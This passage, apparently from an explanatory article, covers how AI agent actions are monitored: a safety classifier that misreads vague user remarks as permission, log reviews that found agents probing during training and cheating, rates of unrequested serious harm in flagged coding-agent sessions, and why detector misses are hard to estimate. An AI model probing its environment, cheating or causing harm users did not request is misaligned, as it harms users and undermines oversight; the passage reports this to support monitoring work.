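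The higher figures need caution, because BestHub's account is second-hand and a language model did much of the labelling, with some human checks. The tasks were deliberately vague, so people might disagree about what the user had authorised. The classifier also never saw 93 of the 253 actions, because auto mode allows some types of action without checking them. But Anthropic's analysis gives a reason to expect classifier errors on vague requests. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

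### Searching ordinary logs

A review of ordinary logs can cover months of work by many agents, so it can find slow or collective behaviour that a short test would miss. It can also find behaviour that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI reviewed millions of past runs this way and found the increase in probing during training, as well as a rise in cheating.

Logs also let a company compare safeguards in real use. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only sessions from users who had agreed to let it analyse their data. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions, and people who choose manual approval may do different work, so auto mode may not account for the whole difference.

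To estimate what the detector missed, reviewers have to examine some sessions it didn't flag. This takes a lot of work when harm is rare. If one tool call in 10,000 is harmful and the detector catches 99 per cent of them, a random sample of a million unflagged calls would contain about one harmful call. Reviewers can look first at calls that move money, delete data or use a new credential, but they may then overlook harm in calls that seem routine. They also can't review anything that wasn't recorded.
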